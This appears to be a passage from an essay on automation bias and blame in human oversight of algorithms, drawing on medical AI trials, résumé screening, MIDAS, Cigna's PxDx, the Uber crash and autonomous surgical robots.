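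Training in AI does not remove the bias either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained no errors. For the other half, they contained deliberate errors in three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

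That difference is an average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial does not show that the doctors would have done better without it. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Clinician.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatologists 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then could change each answer after seeing one from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

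The doctors were less reliable at catching CORA's mistakes. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31. Doctors did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain some of this difference. Still, overseers most need to catch wrong answers that have plausible evidence behind them.

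The counts in the study also imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the doctors would have scored about five points higher by accepting every answer it gave. This was a written test, in which a doctor cannot examine the patient or ask a further question, so the result is a poor guide to whether a clinic needs the doctor. But a hospital that looked only at average accuracy might encourage its doctors to agree with CORA, and it could then hardly blame a doctor for accepting a wrong answer.

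Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. They gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected a wrong judgment in 29. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert already agreed with it, so it understates how often experts gave way when the AI contradicted a correct judgment. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

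### Recruiters who receive biased advice

An overseer may find bias even harder to catch than error, because no single recommendation has to look wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other racial group. The fifth was plainly unsuitable.

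Without AI, or with balanced recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. Biased recommendations changed this a great deal. These were the results for high-status jobs:

| Simulated AI recommendations | How often participants chose more White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favouring White candidates | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 90% |
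| Moderately favouring non-White candidates | 25% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% |

The AI's recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor. When it recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were still much less likely to favour White candidates.

The participants were online volunteers, not professional recruiters, and they had no stake in the outcome. The four candidates were about equally good, so it was reasonable to let a recommendation break the tie, and no single choice was obviously bad. The discrimination appears only when someone adds up hundreds of rounds, which a recruiter who sees five résumés at a time cannot do, though someone at the employer who holds all the records can.

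### Where human review helped

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in one American county, where social workers had to decide which of 4,681 reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen subset of the reports, the workers could consult an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, for each child's risk of being taken into foster care. They did not have to use or follow the score.

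Children whose cases came with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the workers investigated no more families overall. The workers did not just investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score made it easier for them to piece together a family's history, and that they spent more of the discussion on what had changed at home.

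The trial compared workers who had the algorithm with workers who did not. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the algorithm outperformed the algorithm alone, but that estimate rests on simulated alternatives and is less certain than the fall in injuries.

These social workers differed from the résumé screeners in several ways that probably mattered. They had the details of the current allegation, which the algorithm lacked. They had full authority to disagree with the algorithm, and they decided in teams of about five, where members could share their doubts. They had little time, since such decisions usually take minutes. Independent information may therefore matter more than a long review, although the trial did not test the two separately.

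Recruiters also improved on an algorithm in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). On a measure of gender fairness, the algorithm's recommendations scored at most 0.699 alone and 0.791 after recruiters picked from them. The fairest results came when recruiters looked through the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves. Wilson's participants could not search for more candidates because they had to choose from the five résumés on the screen.

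The timing of the AI's suggestion also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring overseers to record their own judgment first. It also recommends that they explain agreements as well as disagreements, that employers keep workloads manageable, and that someone check a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. But judging first does not solve the problem, because the skin doctors had also judged first.

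A warning about a particular case can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the verdicts of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because the other models do much of the checking, a doctor would have a fairly good excuse for missing an error that all three rated green.

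Results from ordinary practice may also be less alarming than those from the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot, but it does not show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

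### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can do this job, although most of the evidence suggests that they cannot. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe. An agency can answer a complaint about its software by pointing to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official if something goes wrong.

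Green cites the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested for shoplifting in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to an image from a shop's camera. The police chief later blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives had a duty to check the match, so the criticism was fair, but it also drew attention away from the decision to use the software.

A more recent example is Avola, a decision-support tool for caseworkers. A public register of government algorithms assures citizens that Avola decides nothing automatically because a caseworker always has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this "a comforting but shaky reassurance". If caseworkers believe that the tool simply applies the law, and their managers tell them the same, they have little reason to question it. The paper analyses how this oversight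 could fail but does not measure how often caseworkers approve errors.

One could reply to Green that these failures come from badly designed oversight. If auditors had ten seconds for each company and did badly, that would not show that accounts cannot be audited. The child protection trial shows that overseers with real authority and information of their own can do well, and the trial of traffic-light ratings shows that a fairly simple change can reduce automation bias.

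This reply refutes the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms at all. It is a much weaker defense of the policies in Green's survey, because a rule that only requires a human to be present does not create the conditions under which humans help. Training and expertise did not prevent large errors in several of the medical experiments, so an agency cannot assume that its own arrangement works.

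Under Green's remedy, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before adopting it. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Results like those from the child protection trial might meet this standard, but the assurance that a caseworker has the final say would not be enough alone.

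### What reviewers changed at MIDAS

Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MIDAS, is usually said to have been wrong in 93% of its automated fraud findings and 44% of those that a person had reviewed. The two figures come from different reviews, which weakens them as a comparison of decisions made with and without a person.

The 93% comes from a partial review in 2016. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the state re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 automated findings and found no fraud in 20,965. The 44% comes from a fuller review that the state completed in August 2017. SBAM, the Small Business Association of Michigan, gives its results:

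| How the state had reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The fairer comparison is therefore between 85% and 44%. If the fuller review included the 22,427 earlier cases, the automated findings it added were wrong only about three-quarters of the time. The error rate evidently depended a good deal on which cases the state reviewed.

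Even the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the investigators helped, because nobody assigned cases to them at random. MIDAS ruled automatically against people who did not answer its questionnaires, so the investigators probably handled more cases in which people had answered and the state knew more about them. They may also have received more cases of real fraud. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the review covered only people who had not appealed. Those who appealed may have had stronger cases, which would distort the comparison further if people in one group appealed more often than people in the other.

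It is also unclear what the investigators did. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said only that these cases had "some level of staff involvement" (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). About halfway through reviewing them, it reported that 72% of the reversals involved quarterly wages it had originally averaged.

Averaging can make an honest person look like a fraud. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, loses the job, and claims unemployment benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaged over the quarter, the wages come to $500 a week, so the person seems to have been working while claiming to be unemployed. An investigator who looked only at the averaged figures would confirm the accusation, however carefully they checked the sums. To find the mistake, they would have to ask the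 employer what it paid each week.

Whatever the investigators contributed, they let through almost 10,000 accusations that the state later withdrew. Those who could have asked for the weekly wages but failed to are partly to blame. The people who built averaging into the process are to blame in both groups of cases.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Some reviewers do not look at the case. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. PxDx checks whether Cigna accepts the test or treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it does not, a Cigna doctor signs the denial. PxDx matches codes and is not a trained model, but the doctor has the same role as an overseer who approves a model's refusals.

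According to the report, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Most claims probably received less time than the average, which a few long reviews could have raised. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that the doctors signed denials in batches, and that fifty took about ten seconds.

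Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said that PxDx speeds up payment for common and fairly cheap procedures. It also said that nobody goes without care because of PxDx, since the review comes after treatment. That answers the charge that PxDx keeps patients from being treated, although a denial still leaves them with the bill. In that response, Cigna did not dispute that the doctors signed without opening the patients' files, which is what matters for oversight.

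Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, arguing among other things that their insurance plans required a doctor to judge whether treatment was medically necessary. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and allowed others to continue. A judge assumes the allegations are true at that stage, so the ruling did not establish what the doctors did.

If the report is right, a Cigna doctor could not have judged even a small share of the 300,000 claims in the time available. But unlike the radiologists who were misled by a wrong suggestion, a doctor who signs a batch without reading it knows that no review has taken place. That doctor is to blame for certifying one anyway, and the managers who designed the process are to blame for asking for the signature.

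### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studies how operators come to take the blame for accidents in automated systems. An operator is in a moral crumple zone when the blame exceeds their control and protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it, even if the operator is partly at fault.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error.

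The operators' decision made the accident worse, but they acted on false information, and managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started it. A presidential commission criticised the plant's management and design, but also said that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, the autopilot switched off and returned control to the pilots just when ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Pilots learn to push the nose down in a stall, but the nose was soon so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to cause the problem.

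French investigators listed the sensors, the warnings, the training and the crew's responses among the causes, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbus aircraft, which gave them little practice flying by hand. The pilots had enough information to save the plane, so Elish does not claim that they were helpless. She objects that designers gave them a task that people are known to do badly, and that American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" however much of the flying the computer does.

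Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its software indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the technicians were not blamed because they had no way of knowing that the machine had failed, and because the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer.

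These cases show that moral crumple zones exist, but not how common they are, because Elish chose famous accidents and studied mostly American coverage of them. They do suggest that the risk of wrongly blaming the operator is greatest soon after a dramatic accident, when the public already knows the operator's last action but not the engineers' earlier choices.

### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez, who sat alone at the wheel, to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against Vasquez were possible.

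The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its final report in November 2019. The board reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her, and the software classifies her as an unknown object that is not moving |
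| 4.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision but holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow down |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes hold of the steering wheel |

The sensors therefore worked well. The software failed because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from crossings, and because it discarded the record of Herzberg's movement whenever it reclassified her. Without that record, it could not tell that she was walking into the car's path.

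Two kinds of braking might still have helped. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the company's software was driving. Elish cites an assessment that the Volvo's system would have stopped the car in time. Uber had also programmed the one-second delay into its software to prevent violent braking at false alarms. It relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

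By a rough calculation, braking without that second's delay would have slowed the car to around 15 miles an hour before it reached Herzberg, instead of the 39 at which it hit her. At 43 miles an hour a car travels about 23 metres in 1.2 seconds, and it needs about 26 metres to stop if it brakes hard on a dry road.

Police found that Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television programme, and the car's inward-facing camera showed her looking down for most of the six seconds before the impact. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg and braked afterwards. The Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or to hit her at a lower speed.

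The Board named her distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's weak safety culture had contributed, through poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators, and a failure to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. Uber had used two operators in each car until a few months before the crash, and its managers seldom checked the recordings that would have shown operators using their phones. The other contributing factors the Board listed included Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of test cars.

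In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person charged, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame. She had one main task, she could have done it, and doing it would probably have saved a life. But she did not write the software, switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking or decide that one operator was enough. Uber could also foresee her failure better than she could foresee the software's. Researchers had known for decades that people are bad at monitoring reliable automation, and Google had already stopped relying on drivers to take over in difficult moments. The criminal case dealt only with her share of the blame.

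### How observers divide the blame

Experiments suggest that the public tends to divide blame in the same way. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) reports how participants judged fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of the car. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

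So people excuse machines mainly when a person has also erred. This is the usual pattern when an overseer misses an error, because the machine must fail before there is an error to miss. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix their cars.

People may blame a driver even when they recognise that the driver could do little. In a 2022 study by Niek Beckers and colleagues, participants read about crashes of partly automated cars and judged the responsibility of the driver, the car and its manufacturer. They accepted that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. Telling a jury about automation bias may therefore not be enough to change its verdict.

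Both studies used short descriptions of imagined crashes. A real court hears evidence for days and applies legal rules, so its conclusions may differ. But most overseers never reach a court. A manager or a newspaper will judge them quickly and on little information, and the experiments are closer to those judgments.

### A test for blame

Overseers should be blamed only for what they could have changed. To work out what that was, we can imagine a careful and competent stranger in the overseer's place, with the same screen, the same number of seconds and the same authority. The overseer could have changed whatever the stranger would have done differently, and the rest of the blame should go to somebody else.

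| Overseer | Could have changed | Could not have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the Uber car | Whether she watched the road and braked | The one-second delay, the disabled brakes, the lack of a second operator |
| Michigan fraud investigator | Whether to ask for weekly wages, if the agency allowed time for it | The use of averaged wages across thousands of cases |
| Cigna doctor | Whether to sign a batch unread | The number of claims and the codes that PxDx flagged |
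| Résumé screener | The choice among five candidates | A racial pattern visible only across hundreds of choices |

The first list should include earlier choices as well as those made in the last few seconds. A Cigna doctor who could not read every file could still have refused to sign, or told a regulator. How much we can ask of overseers depends on what they stood to lose by refusing. A junior employee who would lose their job has a better excuse than a senior doctor who could easily find another.

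We easily overestimate how well the imaginary stranger would do, because an error looks obvious once we know about it. Instead of guessing, an organisation can plant known errors among real cases, with safeguards to stop them from taking effect, and count how many its overseers catch. If they catch nineteen out of twenty, an overseer who misses one should explain why. If they catch only one in three, as the skin doctors did when CORA's wrong answers seemed to have support, whoever decided that this review was good enough should do most of the explaining.

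## The supervising surgeon

A surgeon who supervises a robot seems to have everything the Cigna doctors lacked. She is a named person who could lose her licence, and she is in the room throughout the operation. She has one patient at a time and owes that patient a duty of care, and she can stop without asking anyone's permission. If something goes wrong, the patient knows whom to ask about it.

The supervising surgeon is the favourite example of an accountable overseer, but the example comes from operations in which the surgeon holds the instruments. When a robot makes the movements, she keeps her licence and her duty to the patient but may lose much of her control.

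### Levels of autonomy

How much control the surgeon loses depends on the robot. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) graded 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by the end of 2023. They put 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. The times in this table are estimates based on how each kind of machine works.

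| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does and knows | Time to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Makes every movement and watches the result | None needed, since the instruments stop when her hands do |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out one preset task, such as removing prostate tissue with a water jet | Settles the treatment map, then watches | Ample before the task starts, seconds once it is under way |
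| 3. Conditional autonomy | Plans a task for the particular patient and carries it out | Reviews the plan, then watches | Ample for a bad plan, seconds for a slip in carrying it out |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with little supervision | May know only what the alarms tell her | Whatever the alarm allows |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | Nothing while the operation is under way | None |

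The best-known level 1 robot is the da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console, and the instruments inside the patient follow her hand movements. Level 1 robots can look more independent than they are. In July 2026 UC San Diego announced that two humanoid robots had operated side by side in a preclinical trial, but people were controlling both remotely.

At level 3, a robot called TSolution One plans how to shape a patient's bone for a new joint and then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. She does not make the movements, but she can study the plan beforehand, so she knows roughly where the cutter should be at each moment. Lee and colleagues point out that current robots at levels 2 and 3 limit the risk by requiring the surgeon to decide which automated actions go ahead, but they doubt this will be enough for more autonomous machines.

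The level number by itself is a poor guide to responsibility, because it can differ between scales even when the surgeon's job is the same. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 review that uses a different scale, puts bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery.

Whether the surgeon can approve the movements in advance matters more. A milling robot follows a path that somebody has checked, but a learned system works out its movements from camera images as it goes, using weights that nobody chose one by one. The surgeon may therefore not see a movement until the instrument makes it.

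### Autonomous operations so far

In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University had a learned system carry out part of a gallbladder removal without human help. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that it succeeded on all eight gallbladders they tested. The organs came from dead pigs, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. The robot did only the clipping and cutting, which took 17 steps. According to ZME Science, it corrected itself an average of about six times per procedure.

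The system has two models. One takes camera images and generates a short instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and the other turns the instruction into movement. According to the project page for *SRT-H*, the team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some of these, a person deliberately put the robot in a bad position and then showed it how to recover. During one test, the clip applier reached for two tubes at once, and the first model redirected it to one.

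Eight successes are encouraging but don't establish that the system is reliable. A robot that failed three operations in ten would still succeed eight times in a row about 6% of the time. Small chances of error also add up over a long procedure. If each of the 17 steps had an independent 99% chance of success, the robot would complete them all only 84% of the time.

The robot's ability to correct itself could make it harder to supervise. A surgeon who stopped it at every mistake would interrupt each operation about six times for errors it would have fixed. If she learns to wait, she will probably also wait when the robot makes an error it won't fix.

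Axel Krieger, one of the system's creators, told Courthouse News that "the robot performs the surgery, and the surgeon sits there", reading or listening to what the robot is about to do. This is better information than most overseers get, because the instruction the surgeon reads or hears helps to cause the robot's movement, whereas a language model's stated reason for refusing a loan may have little to do with the refusal. But the surgeon cannot tell from an instruction to clip a duct exactly where the clip will land.

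Yee, Oh and colleagues have since tested a learned system on living rabbits (*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, 2026). They attached sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded operations on four rabbits, and trained a model on 849 of the recordings. They then used the model to remove the appendix from four other rabbits. The surgeon positioned the instruments, pressed a key to tell the system which stage to perform, and could take back control at any time.

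The system completed three of the four operations, from approaching the appendix to making the final cut by electrosurgery, which uses a high-frequency electric current to cut tissue. These runs took 34, 17 and 15 seconds. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped the robot before the model could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week of observation.

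As well as watching, the surgeon pressed keys to mark the stage of the operation. Yee and colleagues had built software to recognise the stage, but its output matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, so they relied on the key presses. The surgeon also had little time to react. The controller limited the arms to 50 millimetres a second, and at that speed an instrument travels 25 millimetres in the half second a person takes to respond.

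Other systems have operated on animals. Yee and colleagues describe earlier work in which a robot joined sections of intestine in living animals, using hand-designed planning software and markers on the tissue. In another study, a system trained in simulation held tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal. Mewburn Ellis' *No Hands on Deck* reports that a robot from the Chinese company Shanghai MedBot removed a pig's gallbladder and got 88% of the steps right at the first attempt. The company said the robot was not yet approved for use on people.

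Learned systems that cut soft tissue on their own do not seem to have reached human patients. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes autonomous surgery as still largely confined to academic research. Nordqvist found in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (2026) that surgeons remain in control in hospitals.

Patients already undergo preset automated surgery, including laser eye surgery and bone milling. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellow Performs World-First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) describes one mixed case, a trial in which a surgeon controlling a robot replaced the lenses of ten patients. According to ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, the robot uses AI to identify the tissues of the eye and help guide its arms.

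### What the law expects of the surgeon

A patient injured by an operation can sue the surgeon for malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. The patient must show that the surgeon fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent surgeon would have done in the same circumstances, and that this caused the injury.

Other surgeons can testify about competent practice in ordinary operations. But hardly anyone has supervised a robot that uses machine learning, so it is unclear how closely a competent surgeon would watch one or when she would take over. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom et al., 2022) notes that the standard of competent practice becomes harder to define as machines make their own decisions.

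American courts once held surgeons liable for other people's mistakes as well as their own. In *McConnell v. Williams*, a Pennsylvania case from 1949, an intern damaged a newborn's sight while treating the baby's eyes. The court held that the obstetrician could be liable, and compared a surgeon's authority over everyone in the operating room to that of a ship's captain, which gave the "captain of the ship" doctrine its name.

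The doctrine made some sense when many hospitals were charities that patients could not sue, because the surgeon might be the only person able to pay. It became less accepted as courts abolished that immunity and operating teams came to include more specialists whom the surgeon did not direct. In 1977 the Texas Supreme Court rejected it in *Sparger v. Worley Hospital*, and asked whether the surgeon had actually had the right to control the nurses' work. Some states still use a version of it.

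Reviving the doctrine for robots, by treating the machine as another member of the surgeon's crew, would make the surgeon pay without establishing who was at fault. The doctrine's old justification would also no longer apply, since a patient can usually sue both the hospital and the robot's manufacturer.

### Whom the manufacturer must warn

Manufacturers have a duty to warn people about the dangers of their products. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a medical product can meet its duty to the patient by warning the doctor, who then weighs the risks and decides what to tell the patient. The warning is much like Matthias's operating manual, because it gives the doctor responsibility along with knowledge of the risks.

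In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (Owens, 2017), the Washington Supreme Court had to decide whether warning the surgeon was enough. In September 2008 a surgeon used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. The surgeon had done at least 80 such operations by open surgery, but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Experts testified that surgeons become confident with the da Vinci only after 150 to 250 procedures.

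Intuitive advised surgeons to choose simple cases for their first unsupervised operations. Taylor was not one:

| Intuitive's advice | Taylor's operation |
|---|---|
| Choose patients with a body mass index below 30 | His was 39 |
| Avoid patients who have had lower abdominal surgery | He had had it three times |
| Tilt the patient steeply, head down | The surgeon did not, because of Taylor's weight |

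During the operation the surgeon found a tear in the wall of Taylor's rectum. Taylor was left incontinent and unable to walk without help, and he died about four years later. A doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death. The surgeon and the hospital settled before trial, and a jury cleared Intuitive.

The Supreme Court set that verdict aside because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. The hospital owned the robot and decided which surgeons could use it, and it had its own duty of care to patients. It could hardly set sensible requirements for surgeons without knowing the robot's risks. Justice Susan Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do.

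The court also held that strict liability, not negligence, governs whether such warnings are adequate. It ordered a new trial but did not find Intuitive's warnings inadequate. The new jury could still consider whether the surgeon's negligence relieved Intuitive of liability.

Justice Barbara Madsen agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital but argued in dissent that only the hospital could enforce it. Taylor's widow, who had continued the case, had already settled her claims against the hospital. The majority's answer is more persuasive on safety grounds, because a warning to the hospital protects patients. However, the law firm Morrison Foerster called the decision an outlier that courts in other states were unlikely to follow.

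The da Vinci only copied the surgeon's movements, yet the court did not treat the surgeon as the only safeguard. A learned system can also be harder to warn about. Intuitive could say which patients to avoid, but the maker of a learned system may not know which patients its robot will handle badly, and could then warn only that it is uncertain.

### Whom the public blames

Jamjoom and colleagues asked members of the public whom they would hold most responsible when robotic surgery harms a patient. Their iRobotSurgeon survey described five imagined cases, and for each one respondents chose the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or another party. The survey received 2,191 completed responses from 78 countries in 2020.

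| What happened | Who made the decisions | Held most responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A major blood vessel is cut while a surgeon operates a robot from another country | Surgeon | Surgeon, 68% |
| A robotic telescope gives a surgeon the wrong information, and a blood vessel is cut | Surgeon | Manufacturer, 70% |
| A robot misplaces a screw in a patient's spine, although the surgeon programmed it correctly | Surgeon planned, robot operated | Manufacturer, 63% |
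| A robot replaces a hip as planned, but the patient's pain gets worse | Surgeon recommended surgery, robot planned and operated | Surgeon, 46% |
| A robot uses a technique it developed itself and cannot manage a complication | Robot | Manufacturer, 37%; surgeon, 33%; hospital, 23% |

Jamjoom and colleagues conclude that people blame surgeons less as robots take over more decisions, but still blame them even when the robot makes every decision. The researchers see a risk that surgeons will end up in a moral crumple zone.

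The cases differ in more than autonomy, which weakens this conclusion. The surgeon was in charge in both of the first two cases, yet most people blamed the surgeon in one and the manufacturer in the other. Whether something malfunctioned seems to have mattered at least as much as who made the decisions. In the hip case nothing malfunctioned and the surgeon had recommended the operation, so it was reasonable to look to the surgeon first.

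The last case is better evidence of a moral crumple zone. The surgeon had only referred the patient for a treatment that clinical trials had found better than the alternatives, yet a third of respondents held the surgeon most responsible. But respondents could choose only one party, so the answers do not show how they would have divided the blame.

Only 308 of the 10,955 answers, just under 3%, said that nobody was responsible, although anyone who thought this had to choose "another party" and write it in. The sample was also not representative, because Jamjoom and colleagues recruited people through social media and by paying $1 per response on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Even so, the answers suggest that a surgeon will find it hard to persuade the public that an injury was simply an accident.

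### The cut duct

A few seconds can determine whether a supervising surgeon deserves blame. Suppose a hospital removes gallbladders with a robot controlled by a learned system. The robot has to cut the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and leave alone the common bile duct, which carries bile to the gut. In one patient, scar tissue has pulled the two ducts close together, and the robot cuts the common bile duct, a serious injury that will need further surgery.

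In the first version of the case, the robot pauses for ten seconds before it cuts. A screen outlines the duct the robot is about to cut, and the surgeon can press a pedal to stop the robot at once. She looks at the outline, does not check where the duct leads, and lets the ten seconds run out.

She had all four things that make an overseer responsible. The pedal gave her power, the outline gave her information, hundreds of gallbladder operations had given her judgment, and she had enough time. Ten seconds might not be long enough to tell the ducts apart among scar tissue, but it is long enough to notice the uncertainty and press the pedal. She could then have taken as long as she needed.

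The supervising surgeon must therefore answer for letting the cut go ahead, and she is to blame if a careful surgeon would have stopped it. Automation bias may be a partial excuse if the outline had been right in her last 300 operations. It may be a better excuse if most other surgeons also let the time run out when they faced the same scene in a simulator.

In the second version, there is no pause and the screen outlines the correct duct. The scissors approach it, then swing 12 millimetres to the side and close on the bile duct. At the speed limit in the rabbit experiment, that movement would take about a quarter of a second. The surgeon hits the pedal half a second after the swing begins, when the bile duct is already cut.

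The surgeon had the same pedal and the same experience as before. But everything she could see was reassuring until the robot made its mistake, and then she had no time to act. Another careful person in her place would have done no better, so it would be wrong to blame her for failing to prevent the cut.

She may still be to blame for something earlier. If the manufacturer had warned against using the robot on patients with scar tissue and she went ahead anyway, her position would resemble that of Taylor's surgeon. She might also have agreed to supervise the robot without proper training. After the injury, she has to arrange the repair and tell the patient truthfully what happened, including which duct the robot cut, though she probably can't explain why the robot cut it.

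The hospital has to explain why it bought this robot and why it let the surgeon use it with the training she had. The hospital may have had little evidence. Lee and colleagues found that only 19 of the 49 robots they reviewed had clinical testing data with their FDA records.

The manufacturer has the most to explain, because somebody there decided that the robot would not pause. A ten-second pause before each of 17 steps would add less than three minutes to an operation. The manufacturer may have had a good reason to leave out some of the pauses, since ten seconds is a long time if an artery is bleeding, but it should be able to say what the reason was.

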